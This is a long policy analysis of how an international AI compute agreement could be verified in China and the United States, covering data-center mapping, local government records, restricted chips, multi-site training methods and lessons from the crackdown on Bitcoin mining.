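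Epoch AI has the largest public map of AI data centers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the map with 13 sites, all in the United States. By late November 2026 it had 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power. As of 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate compares the mapped chips with worldwide chip sales, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both.

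Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted only three Chinese sites among the 60-odd on Epoch AI's map in July. The map now has at least five: one each in Horinger, Wuhu and Zhangbei, and two in Ulanqab (VNET's campus and Envision's new one). Together they have about 337,000 H100e, or 15 to 19 percent of the compute in China, depending on whether the total is the official one or ChinaTalk's. If the map covered the same share of compute in China as it does worldwide, it would include about 500,000 more H100e.

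Epoch AI's map of data centers covers a much larger share of the AI compute in Inner Mongolia than in the rest of China. Trivium China (2026), a firm that analyzes Chinese policy, puts Inner Mongolia's AI compute in May at 277 EFLOPS, or about 277,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at 16-bit precision. At that time, Epoch AI's map showed 123,000 H100e at VNET's site and 41,000 at Horinger, together about 60 percent of the region's official total. Elsewhere in China, the map includes only Wuhu and Zhangbei, which together hold less than 6 percent of the compute outside Inner Mongolia.

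Inner Mongolia's compute is mostly on big new campuses on open land. Much of the compute elsewhere in China is probably in smaller buildings near cities. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The 1.5 million H100 equivalents missing from its map of Chinese data centers would fill about 50 sites of 30,000 each, or 500 sites of 3,000.

Research effort also explains part of the gap. Epoch AI started in the United States, where local governments put many permits online, and it finds sites largely through news, social media and company announcements. It includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, but it looks for the largest ones first. Everlyn and colleagues used mostly Chinese-language sources and found far more Chinese facilities, which had never been secret, though their published estimate covers data centers of all kinds and doesn't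 give the number of AI chips in each.

The gaps in the map can be explained without secret sites. Its coverage of the United States is also less than half, and American companies have no agreement to evade. Secret sites are still possible, though, because a map that starts from announcements would probably miss them.

### The paper trail of local policy

A data center that receives local support in China leaves records in several offices. The planning office registers the project, and an energy review estimates its consumption. A state-owned buyer usually publishes a tender for the equipment and then the winning bidder. If the owner applies for a subsidy, the district may publish the list of recipients, as Beijing E-Town does. Together, these records can give an inspector the address, the owner, the planned power use and sometimes the chip model, which satellites can't show.

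Government records also cover much smaller sites. China's national rules of 2023 require a separate energy review for a project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is about 570 kilowatts on average, enough to run Huawei chips equivalent to fewer than 300 H100s. The smallest sites that satellites can reliably identify are nearly a hundred times larger. However, local authorities hold the files, and the public often sees only a notice of approval.

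Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* shows the kind of detail that becomes public. It names the local company behind the project and the industrial zone in Ulanqab, and lists 130,000 square meters of construction, a substation and a building period from April 2025 to December 2027. It also has errors, such as a total investment of 3 million yuan, of which the company will supply 900 million. The total was probably 3 billion, with the rest from a bank loan.

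Such records help inspectors mainly by showing them where to look. If one of 1,000 Chinese data centers held undeclared chips, inspectors choosing at random would have a 2 percent chance of finding it with the 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft. If energy reviews and satellite images narrowed the list to 100 that included that data center, the chance would be 20 percent.

Documents produced by local industrial policy help inspectors find data centers that a city or company has simply failed to report. Local governments that compete for investment have good reason to advertise these sites, and many officials and contractors leave records. A central government that meant to hide a cluster would keep it out of subsidy programs and public tenders, so the documents would be of little use except to show which sites can be ruled out.

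### Restricted chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to find that 39 planned data centers in western China relied on more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that 70 percent of the capacity, about 80,500 chips, was to go to one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Most of the other 38 projects were in Xinjiang or Qinghai. One of the larger ones, by the energy company Nyocor, was to start with 250 servers and grow to 625, or about 5,000 chips.

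The files listed hardware that other evidence could hardly have revealed, but it is doubtful that anyone delivered it. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg that they had not heard of the projects and doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 chips. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted chips in all, but the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 in 2024 alone. The chips could therefore have existed, but this does not show that they reached Yiwu.

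Satellite images could partly settle the question. At about 1 MW per 1,000 H100e, the Yiwu site would need about 80 MW, and its cooling equipment should be visible. Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs and named only VNET's site and Wuhu as likely to match Horinger, which has almost exactly the compute planned for Yiwu. But Yiwu is in Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight national hubs, so they may not have looked there. An inspector with the Yiwu approval would know where to look, and a high-resolution image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars.

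C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 and found American and Taiwanese technology in data center projects across the region. One contract, for a vocational school run by a paramilitary organization under US sanctions, required American processors, graphics cards and facial recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and curfews. C4ADS also found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four data centers in the region and has contracts with the same paramilitary organization.

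This investigation is about surveillance and export controls, and much of the hardware would not count under an agreement on AI compute. The chips in the school's contract were below the threshold for US export rules. The work matters to a verifier because, even in one of China's most politically sensitive regions, government documents from recent years were open enough for outsiders to identify equipment, buyers and suppliers. But C4ADS was reading officials' requirements and, like Bloomberg, could not use them to count the equipment that had arrived.

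### Whether the records will last

There seems to be no public count of how many Chinese project documents go offline each year. Since about 2022, several Chinese commercial databases have restricted access from abroad, including services that show who owns a company. Other records remain available, and Epoch AI used a government notice from September 2026 to date a building at Horinger.

The content of the documents may change more than their number. Now that Beijing restricts foreign AI chips, a local office that names an H100 in a tender could get into trouble with the central government, so a vague performance figure is safer. Companies have the opposite incentive with domestic chips, because they have to prove they use them to qualify for cheap power or a server subsidy. If these rules last, the paper trail will probably get better for Huawei chips and worse for smuggled ones, which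 inspectors most need help finding.

Foreign attention could also lead officials to publish less. After Bloomberg's report, officials in Xinjiang would know that journalists read their approvals. An agreement could protect this source by requiring each side to keep publishing certain records, such as energy reviews for projects above a set size. The United States might object to this requirement, since American developers often use nondisclosure agreements with local officials.

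### Announced chips that have not arrived

China announces many more data centers than it builds, at least at first. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data center equipment installer Introl, counts more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024 and just over 150 completed. Much of the difference was delay, because more than 500 centers were in use by June 2026, though a finished center may still have few chips.

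Trivium China found in May that operating projects made up only 7.46 percent of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing. Envision's campus in Ulanqab, advertised with room for a million chips, is a similar case. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) reports that the first phase has 120 MW, which two large technology companies have already taken. Epoch AI estimated that this phase has 118 MW and the equivalent of 48,000 H100 chips, about 5 percent of the compute that Envision advertised for the finished site.

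Adding up announcements can still give a sensible total. In May 2025, Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more than 750 EFLOPS of planned AI compute, and the official count a month later was 788 EFLOPS. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Strider's total included unbuilt projects and may have missed many existing ones. Strider also compared its total with an official target of 105 EFLOPS for 2025, but that target probably uses the 32-bit format, which would greatly exaggerate the gap.

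Companies outside China also exaggerate their progress. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structure of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, was complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the claim with a satellite image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. Khazna first promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025 and later postponed completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

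When officials exaggerate a site's computing power, they create false leads for inspectors. A treaty partner could truthfully declare 48,000 H100e at a site that its officials had advertised as twenty times larger, and would look dishonest to anyone who relied on the press release. Satellite images can clear up many such cases, because missing buildings and cooling are easy to see. They are less useful when the building is finished and the dispute is about how many of its racks are full.

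## Training one model across several sites

A data hall with 1,000 H100e is hard to find, but it would need more than nine years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on its own. It matters to an agreement with a limit that high only if its chips can help train the same model as chips at other sites.

### Why chips have to exchange updates

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest way to divide the work is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of a batch of text. Each group then computes a gradient, a list with one proposed adjustment for every parameter. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change. Without the averaging, they would end up with different models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

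For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one exchange moves 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. That takes 160 seconds on a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates to train. At 160 seconds each, that many exchanges would take 435 days. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) puts many long-distance links under 10 Gbps, at which one exchange would take at least 27 minutes.

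Every chip also has to wait for the slowest one. *Agora* (2026) notes that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty chips or memory. Long-distance links add more things that can fail.

### Exchanging less often

Each site can train alone for many steps before the sites average their changes. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. With 100 steps between exchanges, the run above would need 2,350 exchanges, taking 4.4 days instead of 435. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut that to 26 hours. Newer versions of DiLoCo also keep the chips computing while the data moves. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports reducing communication by a factor of up to 3,000 compared with an exchange at every step.

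The cost is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them works less well. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5, according to Epoch AI. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run on N sites needs

1.5^(log₈ N)

times as much computing as a run at one site. That is 1.15 times for two sites, 1.8 for 20 and 6 for 10,000.

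With this penalty, completing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days would require about 20 average Chinese computing centers, or 4 percent of the country's total, instead of 11. An agreement that exempted every site below 33,000 H100e would therefore allow a developer to carry out a forbidden run without hiding any sites.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that train models together over the internet. The companies have far more compute, but the communities have published more about their methods.

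| Run | Parameters | Sites and links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Undisclosed | Several nearby buildings | A leading commercial model |
| Nvidia test (May 2025) | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | Similar method to Google's |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | More than 800 participants on the internet | Further training of an existing model |
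| Nous Research, Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Internet | At most about 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant AI, Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |

At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. The network that trained Covenant-72B had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run on it would take three and a half years. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically feasible, but doubts that the groups training over the internet will gather enough chips this decade. A government could assign chips it already controls, so this doubt does not apply to it.

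INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Participants can generate answers separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need to communicate less. As developers use more of their computing power for this kind of training, splitting training across sites gets easier.

### Links between American campuses

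American companies consider distributed training mainly because no single place has enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. The links would carry 6 million Gbps, enough for the sites to exchange updates at every training step and keep their copies of the model in sync. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the data centers' construction cost, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

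Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need about 10 GW, because linked sites are harder to build and run. Microsoft nevertheless plans a network for training across distant regions, and Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement for a webinar, says that the cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two data centers 83 km apart with a 136,000 Gbps link. That link could carry the 2-terabyte exchange in an eighth of a second.

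These projects are too large to hide, but they complicate the inspection of declared sites. A company could split a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run evenly between two campuses, keeping each below a 10²⁶ limit that the whole run exceeds. Inspectors would have to compare records between sites and add up the computation used for each model.

### China's Future Network Test Facility

In December 2025, Chinese state media reported that a new optical network across 40 cities could pool distant computing centers with 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes the facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation, as infrastructure for testing new kinds of network.

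The 98 percent figure comes from Liu Yunjie, who leads the project. *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (金, 2025), a Science and Technology Daily article, quotes him and describes the 3 December demonstration, which involved no AI training. Engineers sent 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to a university in Wuhan in about 1.6 hours. The article says this used to take 699 days over the ordinary internet, but that implies a connection of under 10 megabits per second, slower than many homes have. A second comparison is more informative. When engineers added competing traffic, a reserved 50 Gbps channel kept its speed, while an ordinary one fell from 42 Gbps to less than 1 Gbps.

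The training result probably comes from a white paper that Purple Mountain Laboratories (2025), a research institute in Nanjing, published with a partner four months earlier. The team trained a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20 chips, first in one cluster and then split between Qingyang and Hangzhou, which were linked by 2,000 km of fiber.

| Test | Seconds per step | Speed relative to one site |
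|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, sending data while computing | 64.4 | 94% |
| Two sites, larger batch | 214.8, against 210.4 at one site | 98% |
| Two sites, competing traffic on an ordinary link | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, link limited to 400 Mbps | 185.3 | 33% |

The 98 percent figure was measured on a very small system. Its 24 chips amount to about 3.5 H100e, and a 10²⁶ FLOP training run completed in 100 days would need more than 9,000 times that computing power. The team measured speed but did not report the quality of a finished model.

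The method is also hard to scale up. The team split the model's layers into six consecutive blocks and passed intermediate results from block to block, so the two sites never had to average gradients. To use many more chips this way, a developer runs several such chains of blocks side by side, and each chain needs its own share of the long-distance link. The team ran two chains on 32 chips but gave no efficiency figure for them.

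Liu also told the newspaper that a model of this size needs more than 500,000 steps of about 16 seconds each. At the white paper's 64 seconds per step, training would take more than a year, so he was probably describing a larger system that the white paper doesn't cover.

The team wants to help companies adapt existing models on a few dozen rented chips that would otherwise be idle, not to train a leading model. According to the white paper, China's advanced chips are "few, mixed and scattered" (少、杂、散), partly because local governments treat computing centers as public works and spread chips among cities. The white paper also says that companies training general-purpose models use at most three sites, which are close together and have the same owner and the same kind of chip.

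### Mixed chips

Chips from different makers differ in speed, memory and software, and fast chips lose time waiting for slow ones. Purple Mountain Laboratories added four cards from the Chinese designer Iluvatar CoreX to its 24 H20s and reported 95 percent of the original speed per card. The white paper doesn't say whether the Chinese cards are faster than the H20. If they are, this average hides some of the loss. The paper also mentions a run by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two state telecom operators that mixed chips over 1,500 km, but criticizes such projects for publishing few details.

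Mixing chip types is less of a problem when sites exchange updates rarely. Each site can use one kind of chip and the software written for it, and the sites only have to agree on the format of the updates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites experiments, including *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), that mixed chip types in one run without making the model worse. China's mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips would therefore slow a distributed run but probably not prevent it.

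### Whether a hidden run would be caught

Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer that keeps every site below the 16 H100e limit in MIRI's draft agreement and connects the sites over the ordinary internet. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments. In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory. With that limit, a secret run at the scale of leading models would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that such a run would stay secret, but its arguments for this vary in strength.

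Electricity use and heat would not reveal sites this small. Rahman adds that inspectors who found one might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

Internet traffic is a weak clue too. With 100 steps between exchanges, each site in the trillion-parameter example would send an average of about 4 Gbps over 100 days. That would stand out in an office building, but compression can reduce it to a small fraction of that rate. MIRI acknowledges that an evader could disguise the traffic and relies on inspectors finding evidence at one site that leads to the others.

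MIRI also expects governments to locate nearly all AI chips when the agreement starts, leaving few to hide. Smuggled chips are hard to locate because they have no reliable sales records.

The strongest argument that such a run would be hard to hide is the number of people involved. MIRI expects a run at the scale of leading models to need tens of thousands of small sites, each visited by technicians. If every site independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exposed during the run, ten sites would all escape notice 99 percent of the time, but 5,000 would do so less than 1 percent of the time. Using more sites therefore makes the whole operation harder to keep secret, even though each site is harder to see.

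This argument is weaker if the evader is a government. It could choose staff with security clearances and use buildings it already guards, so the chances of exposure would be lower and no longer independent. China or the United States could also veto challenge inspections.

### Which thresholds survive

Rahman's results show how much the size of the banned run matters. The costs below are for hardware alone, before MIRI's added memory limit.

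| Size of run | Rule that uses this limit | Cost if every site stays below 16 H100e | Equivalent run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

At 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that evades the limit by training across small sites benefits from only about a fifth of the computing power it uses. Small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one far past the point where more training helps much. The run would also need thousands of sites. A 10²⁶ FLOP limit therefore remains effective against distributed training, provided the agreement also requires small clusters to be registered.

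A 10²⁴ limit is much harder to enforce. A handful of small sites would be enough to exceed it, too few for whistleblowers or random inspections to detect reliably, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on tracking chips. Further training of an existing model is even easier to distribute, and MIRI's draft sets an even lower limit for it.

### Whether this is a Chinese problem

The methods are public, and much of the research comes from Google and American start-ups. The United States also has more compute to combine. Even excluding the large sites that Epoch AI listed in June, it has roughly 13 million H100e, about seven times China's total.

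Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argued in March 2025 that governments could still detect distributed training because few companies had enough chips and their sites were large. Those conditions fit the United States better than China. Concentrated ownership also makes it easier for American companies to link sites, since Google or Microsoft can own the chips at both ends and the fiber between them.

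In China, the centers that would need to cooperate often belong to different cities and companies. Purple Mountain Laboratories concludes that ownership is now a bigger obstacle than differences between chips, because operators protect their data, control their own job queues and don't fully trust one another. In one of its tests, another job took the chips in Qingyang before the training could start, and the scheduler had to displace that job. Local competition thus gives China more small sites that could work together, but makes it harder for them to cooperate without an order from Beijing or a shared national network.

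## Whether Beijing can count and bind local capacity

An AI agreement would carry Beijing's signature, but the chips belong to companies and cities across the country. The central government could give a false count because local officials misled it or because it chose to hide something. Its administrative controls can reduce the risk of an honest mistake, but they don't protect a foreign verifier against deliberate concealment.

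### Approvals and energy reviews

The NDRC, China's main planning agency, has used project approval to slow the rush to build data centers. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, it banned small computing projects funded by local authorities and began to look for purchase contracts and a minimum level of use. Over about 18 months, developers and local governments scrapped more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Weak demand probably ended some of them, so not all of the cancellations are evidence of Beijing's control.

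Energy reviews give officials more detail, because most large sites can't legally open without one. National rules revised in 2025 give the central government a larger role, according to China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system*. Inner Mongolia's implementing rules, in force since September 2025, set out which office reviews which applications, with limits in tonnes of standard coal. The table converts those limits into average power, and then into a number of Huawei chips, using the Horinger campus's rate of power use and adding a fifth for cooling.

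| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal) | Average power | Huawei chips it could run | Who reviews the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Under 0.9 MW | Under 370 H100e | Nobody; the builder files a short declaration |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | 370 to 1,800 H100e | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | 1,800 to 3,700 H100e | City |
| 10,000 to 500,000 | 9.3 to 190 MW | 3,700 to 75,000 H100e | Regional government |
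| 500,000 or more | 190 MW or more | 75,000 H100e or more | NDRC, in sectors it designates |

A site with Huawei chips equivalent to 33,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days, would draw about 83 MW. The regional government would review it, but the NDRC normally would not. Beijing therefore depends on provinces for information about sites that an agreement would certainly cover.

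The rules bar builders from splitting a project to escape review, and a site that uses over 10 percent more energy than its approval allows has to correct the problem. The regional government can suspend a city's authority to review projects if the city does the job badly. But projects that involve state secrets need neither a review nor the short declaration, so a military data center could legally be missing from these files.

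China Policy notes that supervision after approval has been weak. Beijing's municipal planning commission checked two data center projects online on 2 December 2025 and found no violations. An online check can compare documents but can't confirm what hardware is in the racks.

### Orders about which chips to use

Beijing has also regulated which chips data centers use. In August 2025 it began requiring them to buy at least half of their chips from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Three months later it banned foreign chips from new state-funded projects. According to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide the others case by case. One private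 developer in the northwest, which had received state funds and planned to use Nvidia chips, suspended its project before construction began.

Most Chinese data centers have received some state funding, so the order could reach a large part of the industry. However, Reuters' sources didn't know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

### The survey of chips

China already collects much of what it would have to declare under an agreement. *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2025) passed on an instruction from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) that every computing center with more than 100 standard racks enter its details in a national registration system. A hundred racks is 250 kilowatts, or roughly 120 H100e of Huawei chips. That is far below the 33,000 H100e that a 10²⁶ limit implies, but well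 above the 16 H100e in MIRI's draft agreement.

In April 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration, a newer agency under the NDRC, ordered a second national survey. Shanghai's notice asked companies for the number of chips at each site, the share made in China, the investment, the racks in use and the share of green power. It covered operating, unfinished and planned sites. Companies were responsible for the accuracy of their answers and could not normally change them afterwards.

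Shanghai issued the survey notice on 17 April and required companies to submit stamped forms and a USB stick by 22 April. Nobody could inspect the country's data centers in that time, so the results depend on what companies reported. Local departments collected the forms, which gave them a chance to influence the answers. The notice also forbade companies to pass the data to anyone else, so a foreign verifier could get the results only from the Chinese government.

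Beijing can at least count its large sites. At the end of June 2026, officials counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A verifier who set a high size threshold would want the list of those facilities first.

### The 2 trillion yuan network

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on AI data centers. According to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), the plan would join the country's scattered computing facilities into one network by 2028. The state companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including the chips. Government bonds would supply much of the money. Bloomberg's sources said the details could change.

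Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given this figure in January 2025, when they presented guidelines for national data infrastructure. Trivium also considers the sum small, since it comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies expect to invest $760 billion in 2026.

Trivium is right about the number, but the two announcements may not cover the same things. NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) deals mainly with a national system for cataloguing and exchanging data, and treats computing as one of its foundations. The reported operators and the 80 percent target matter more to a verifier than the sum. If two centrally owned telecom companies ran most of the network, Beijing could get records directly from them rather than through hundreds of city-owned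 investment companies. The network would still leave out the clusters that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance build for themselves, unless Beijing required those companies to join.

The chip target may also be hard to meet. SMIC's most advanced stable production process is running at more than 93 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. By one estimate, domestic suppliers will cover only about 76 percent of Chinese demand for AI chips in 2030.

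### How a trading platform could become an inventory

To sell idle computing power in one city to a customer in another, a platform needs data on what hardware exists, where it is and whether it is available. MIIT's plan for connecting computing resources would give each resource a standard identifier that encodes its owner, industry, location, type and specification. The platform would monitor each resource's availability, and the scheduling system would record the jobs it assigns. These records would cover much of what a verifier wants in a declaration and provide some evidence of use.

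Unlike a treaty inventory, MIIT's plan covers only "public" computing, meaning capacity offered to outside users. It identifies pools of computing power, so an operator could move hardware around within a pool without changing the record, whereas a treaty inventory would need serial numbers. Operators also supply the information themselves. A verifier could still learn something from old entries, because operators made them for commercial reasons before any agreement gave them a motive to lie.

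Two central agencies are building such systems. MIIT's is the China Computing Power Platform. Ten provinces had connected their own platforms to it by August 2025, according to Zhu's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (2025). In January 2026 MIIT ordered automatic monitoring of all 31 provinces and the most important computing companies by the end of the year, with checks on data quality, according to 环球网. In September 2026 Xinhua announced in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* that all 31 provincial platforms had joined.

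That announcement also listed the problems the system was meant to solve, including scattered facilities, unclear basic figures and slow monitoring. Chinese officials share some of the concerns that a foreign verifier would have. He Baohong, chief engineer of the government institute CAICT, said the platform made it possible to establish the national total. But a connected provincial platform shows only the data centers that report to it.

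The National Data Administration publishes a more useful measure, the amount of computing capacity connected to its monitoring platform. At the end of March 2026, the platform covered 1,370 EFLOPS of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, about 72 percent, according to CGTN (2026). By late August it covered 1,450 EFLOPS, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The national total had already reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June, so coverage had fallen to about 66 percent or less.

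About 735,000 H100e of capacity is outside the platform, enough for 22 forbidden runs at once. Officials include it in the national total, so it isn't secret, but Beijing has weaker evidence about it than about capacity on the platform.

CGTN also reports that the eight national hubs hold more than 80 percent of China's AI compute. Those hubs lie mostly within 14 provincial-level regions, so Beijing could check most of the country's capacity by sending teams to fewer than half of the provinces.

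### False figures

Local officials have misled Beijing before. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, some in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. The problem eased only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. In January 2018, Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40 percent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. If the region's official AI compute of 277 EFLOPS were exaggerated as much, about 111,000 H100e of it would not exist.

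Local leaders have little reason to care about an accurate register. Graylin writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A local AI company that does well on all four would have powerful allies if inspectors came. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and tend to enforce rules in campaigns, so they would find it hard to overrule those allies on their own.

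A register may overstate domestic computing power, because some cities already exaggerate it in announcements, and understate restricted Nvidia chips, because their owners have reason to leave them out. Central inspection teams could correct an exaggeration with a visit, but to find unlisted chips they would need to know which building to enter.

### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

In May 2021 the central government ordered a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers compete to add records to the currency's public ledger. Mining resembles AI computing in that it needs a lot of electricity, cities had welcomed it, and Beijing had to find equipment scattered over many provinces.

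The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners who used cooperating services. China's share was about 46 percent in April 2021, zero in July and August, 22 percent in September and 21 percent in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers thought that miners had probably kept working throughout and hidden behind foreign internet connections, which would make the zero an error in the data. The ban seems to have cut China's share by a little more than half.

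Officials had good tools for detecting cryptocurrency mining. Grid companies looked for its steady, round-the-clock power demand, and provinces traced internet traffic. In Zhejiang, investigators screened 4,699 internet addresses and linked 184 of them to 77 organizations suspected of mining with public resources, so state ownership evidently did not guarantee compliance.

The most relevant case comes from Fuzhou, Jiangxi, where Party secretary Xiao Yi gave a cryptocurrency mining company subsidies and secure electricity from 2017. The company ran more than 160,000 machines and at times used about a tenth of the city's power. To hide this, Xiao had officials fabricate statistical reports and change how they classified the electricity. Beijing took about four years to catch him, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. The officials had falsified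 the kind of records that a verifier would use to find an undeclared data center.

The ban has not ended cryptocurrency mining. In July 2024 the central plan for greener data centers still told officials to keep cracking down on mining inside data centers. By October 2025 China had about 14 percent of the world's Bitcoin hashrate, or 145 exahashes per second, according to the data firm Hashrate Index. At a typical 20 joules per terahash, that takes about 2.9 GW, the same power that 35 sites would use if each had Huawei chips equivalent to 33,000 H100s. In December 2025 people in the industry reported a new round of shutdowns in Xinjiang.

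The mining case does not show that 35 AI data centers could be hidden from Beijing. Mining machines work independently, so their owners can scatter them in sheds beside power stations, while a training cluster needs fast networks and skilled staff. Local officials may also have tolerated mining because miners bought surplus electricity, and Beijing may have had more urgent things to enforce. An agreement that Xi had signed personally would get more attention. But the case still suggests that small sites would be hard to find and low thresholds hard to enforce. If an order to declare AI chips accounted for 90 percent of China's compute, the remaining 10 percent would be about 220,000 H100e, enough for six prohibited training runs.

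### Foreign inspectors in China

China has admitted nuclear inspectors for decades under an agreement with the IAEA that took effect in 1989. As a recognized nuclear weapons state, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer, and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect. It has inspected only a few, including a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi and a small research reactor near Beijing, although China now has about 60 power reactors. China accepted an additional protocol in 2002, but this mainly requires it to report nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

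These inspections show that Beijing will let foreigners into sensitive buildings and can make the operators cooperate. They are weak evidence about undeclared sites, because they were never meant to find any. The nuclear industry also differs from AI computing, most importantly in that a few central state-owned companies run almost all of it and its regulators are technically skilled, though not independent of the government.

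The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match, since its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants in many provinces. According to China's 2010 defense white paper, the country had received more than 240 inspections under the treaty and had set up central and local offices to carry it out. An AI agreement could copy that arrangement. A local treaty office with its own budget would give some officials in each province a career interest in accurate declarations, which the four usual measures of success do not.

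### What Washington can count

The United States publishes no national figure for AI computing power, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). It also has no equivalent of China's registration system. States and counties issue most of the permits, and under the Constitution the federal government can't order state officials to run a federal program, so it would have to regulate the companies directly.

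In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that let the president demand information from industry. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. No Chinese site was then known to be that large, so the American threshold would have been of little use in a joint agreement. But the episode suggests that the American government could collect such reports within months if a president wanted them.

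Private ownership would make inspections slower. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention required the government to get a warrant if an owner refused to let inspectors in. A cloud company could use the same protection to delay a visit.

The American count would still be easier in one respect, because five companies own most of the compute at large American sites and report to shareholders and auditors. Washington could cover most of the country's chips with a handful of legal demands. Beijing has a system for surveying hundreds of owners, but it doubts some of their answers.

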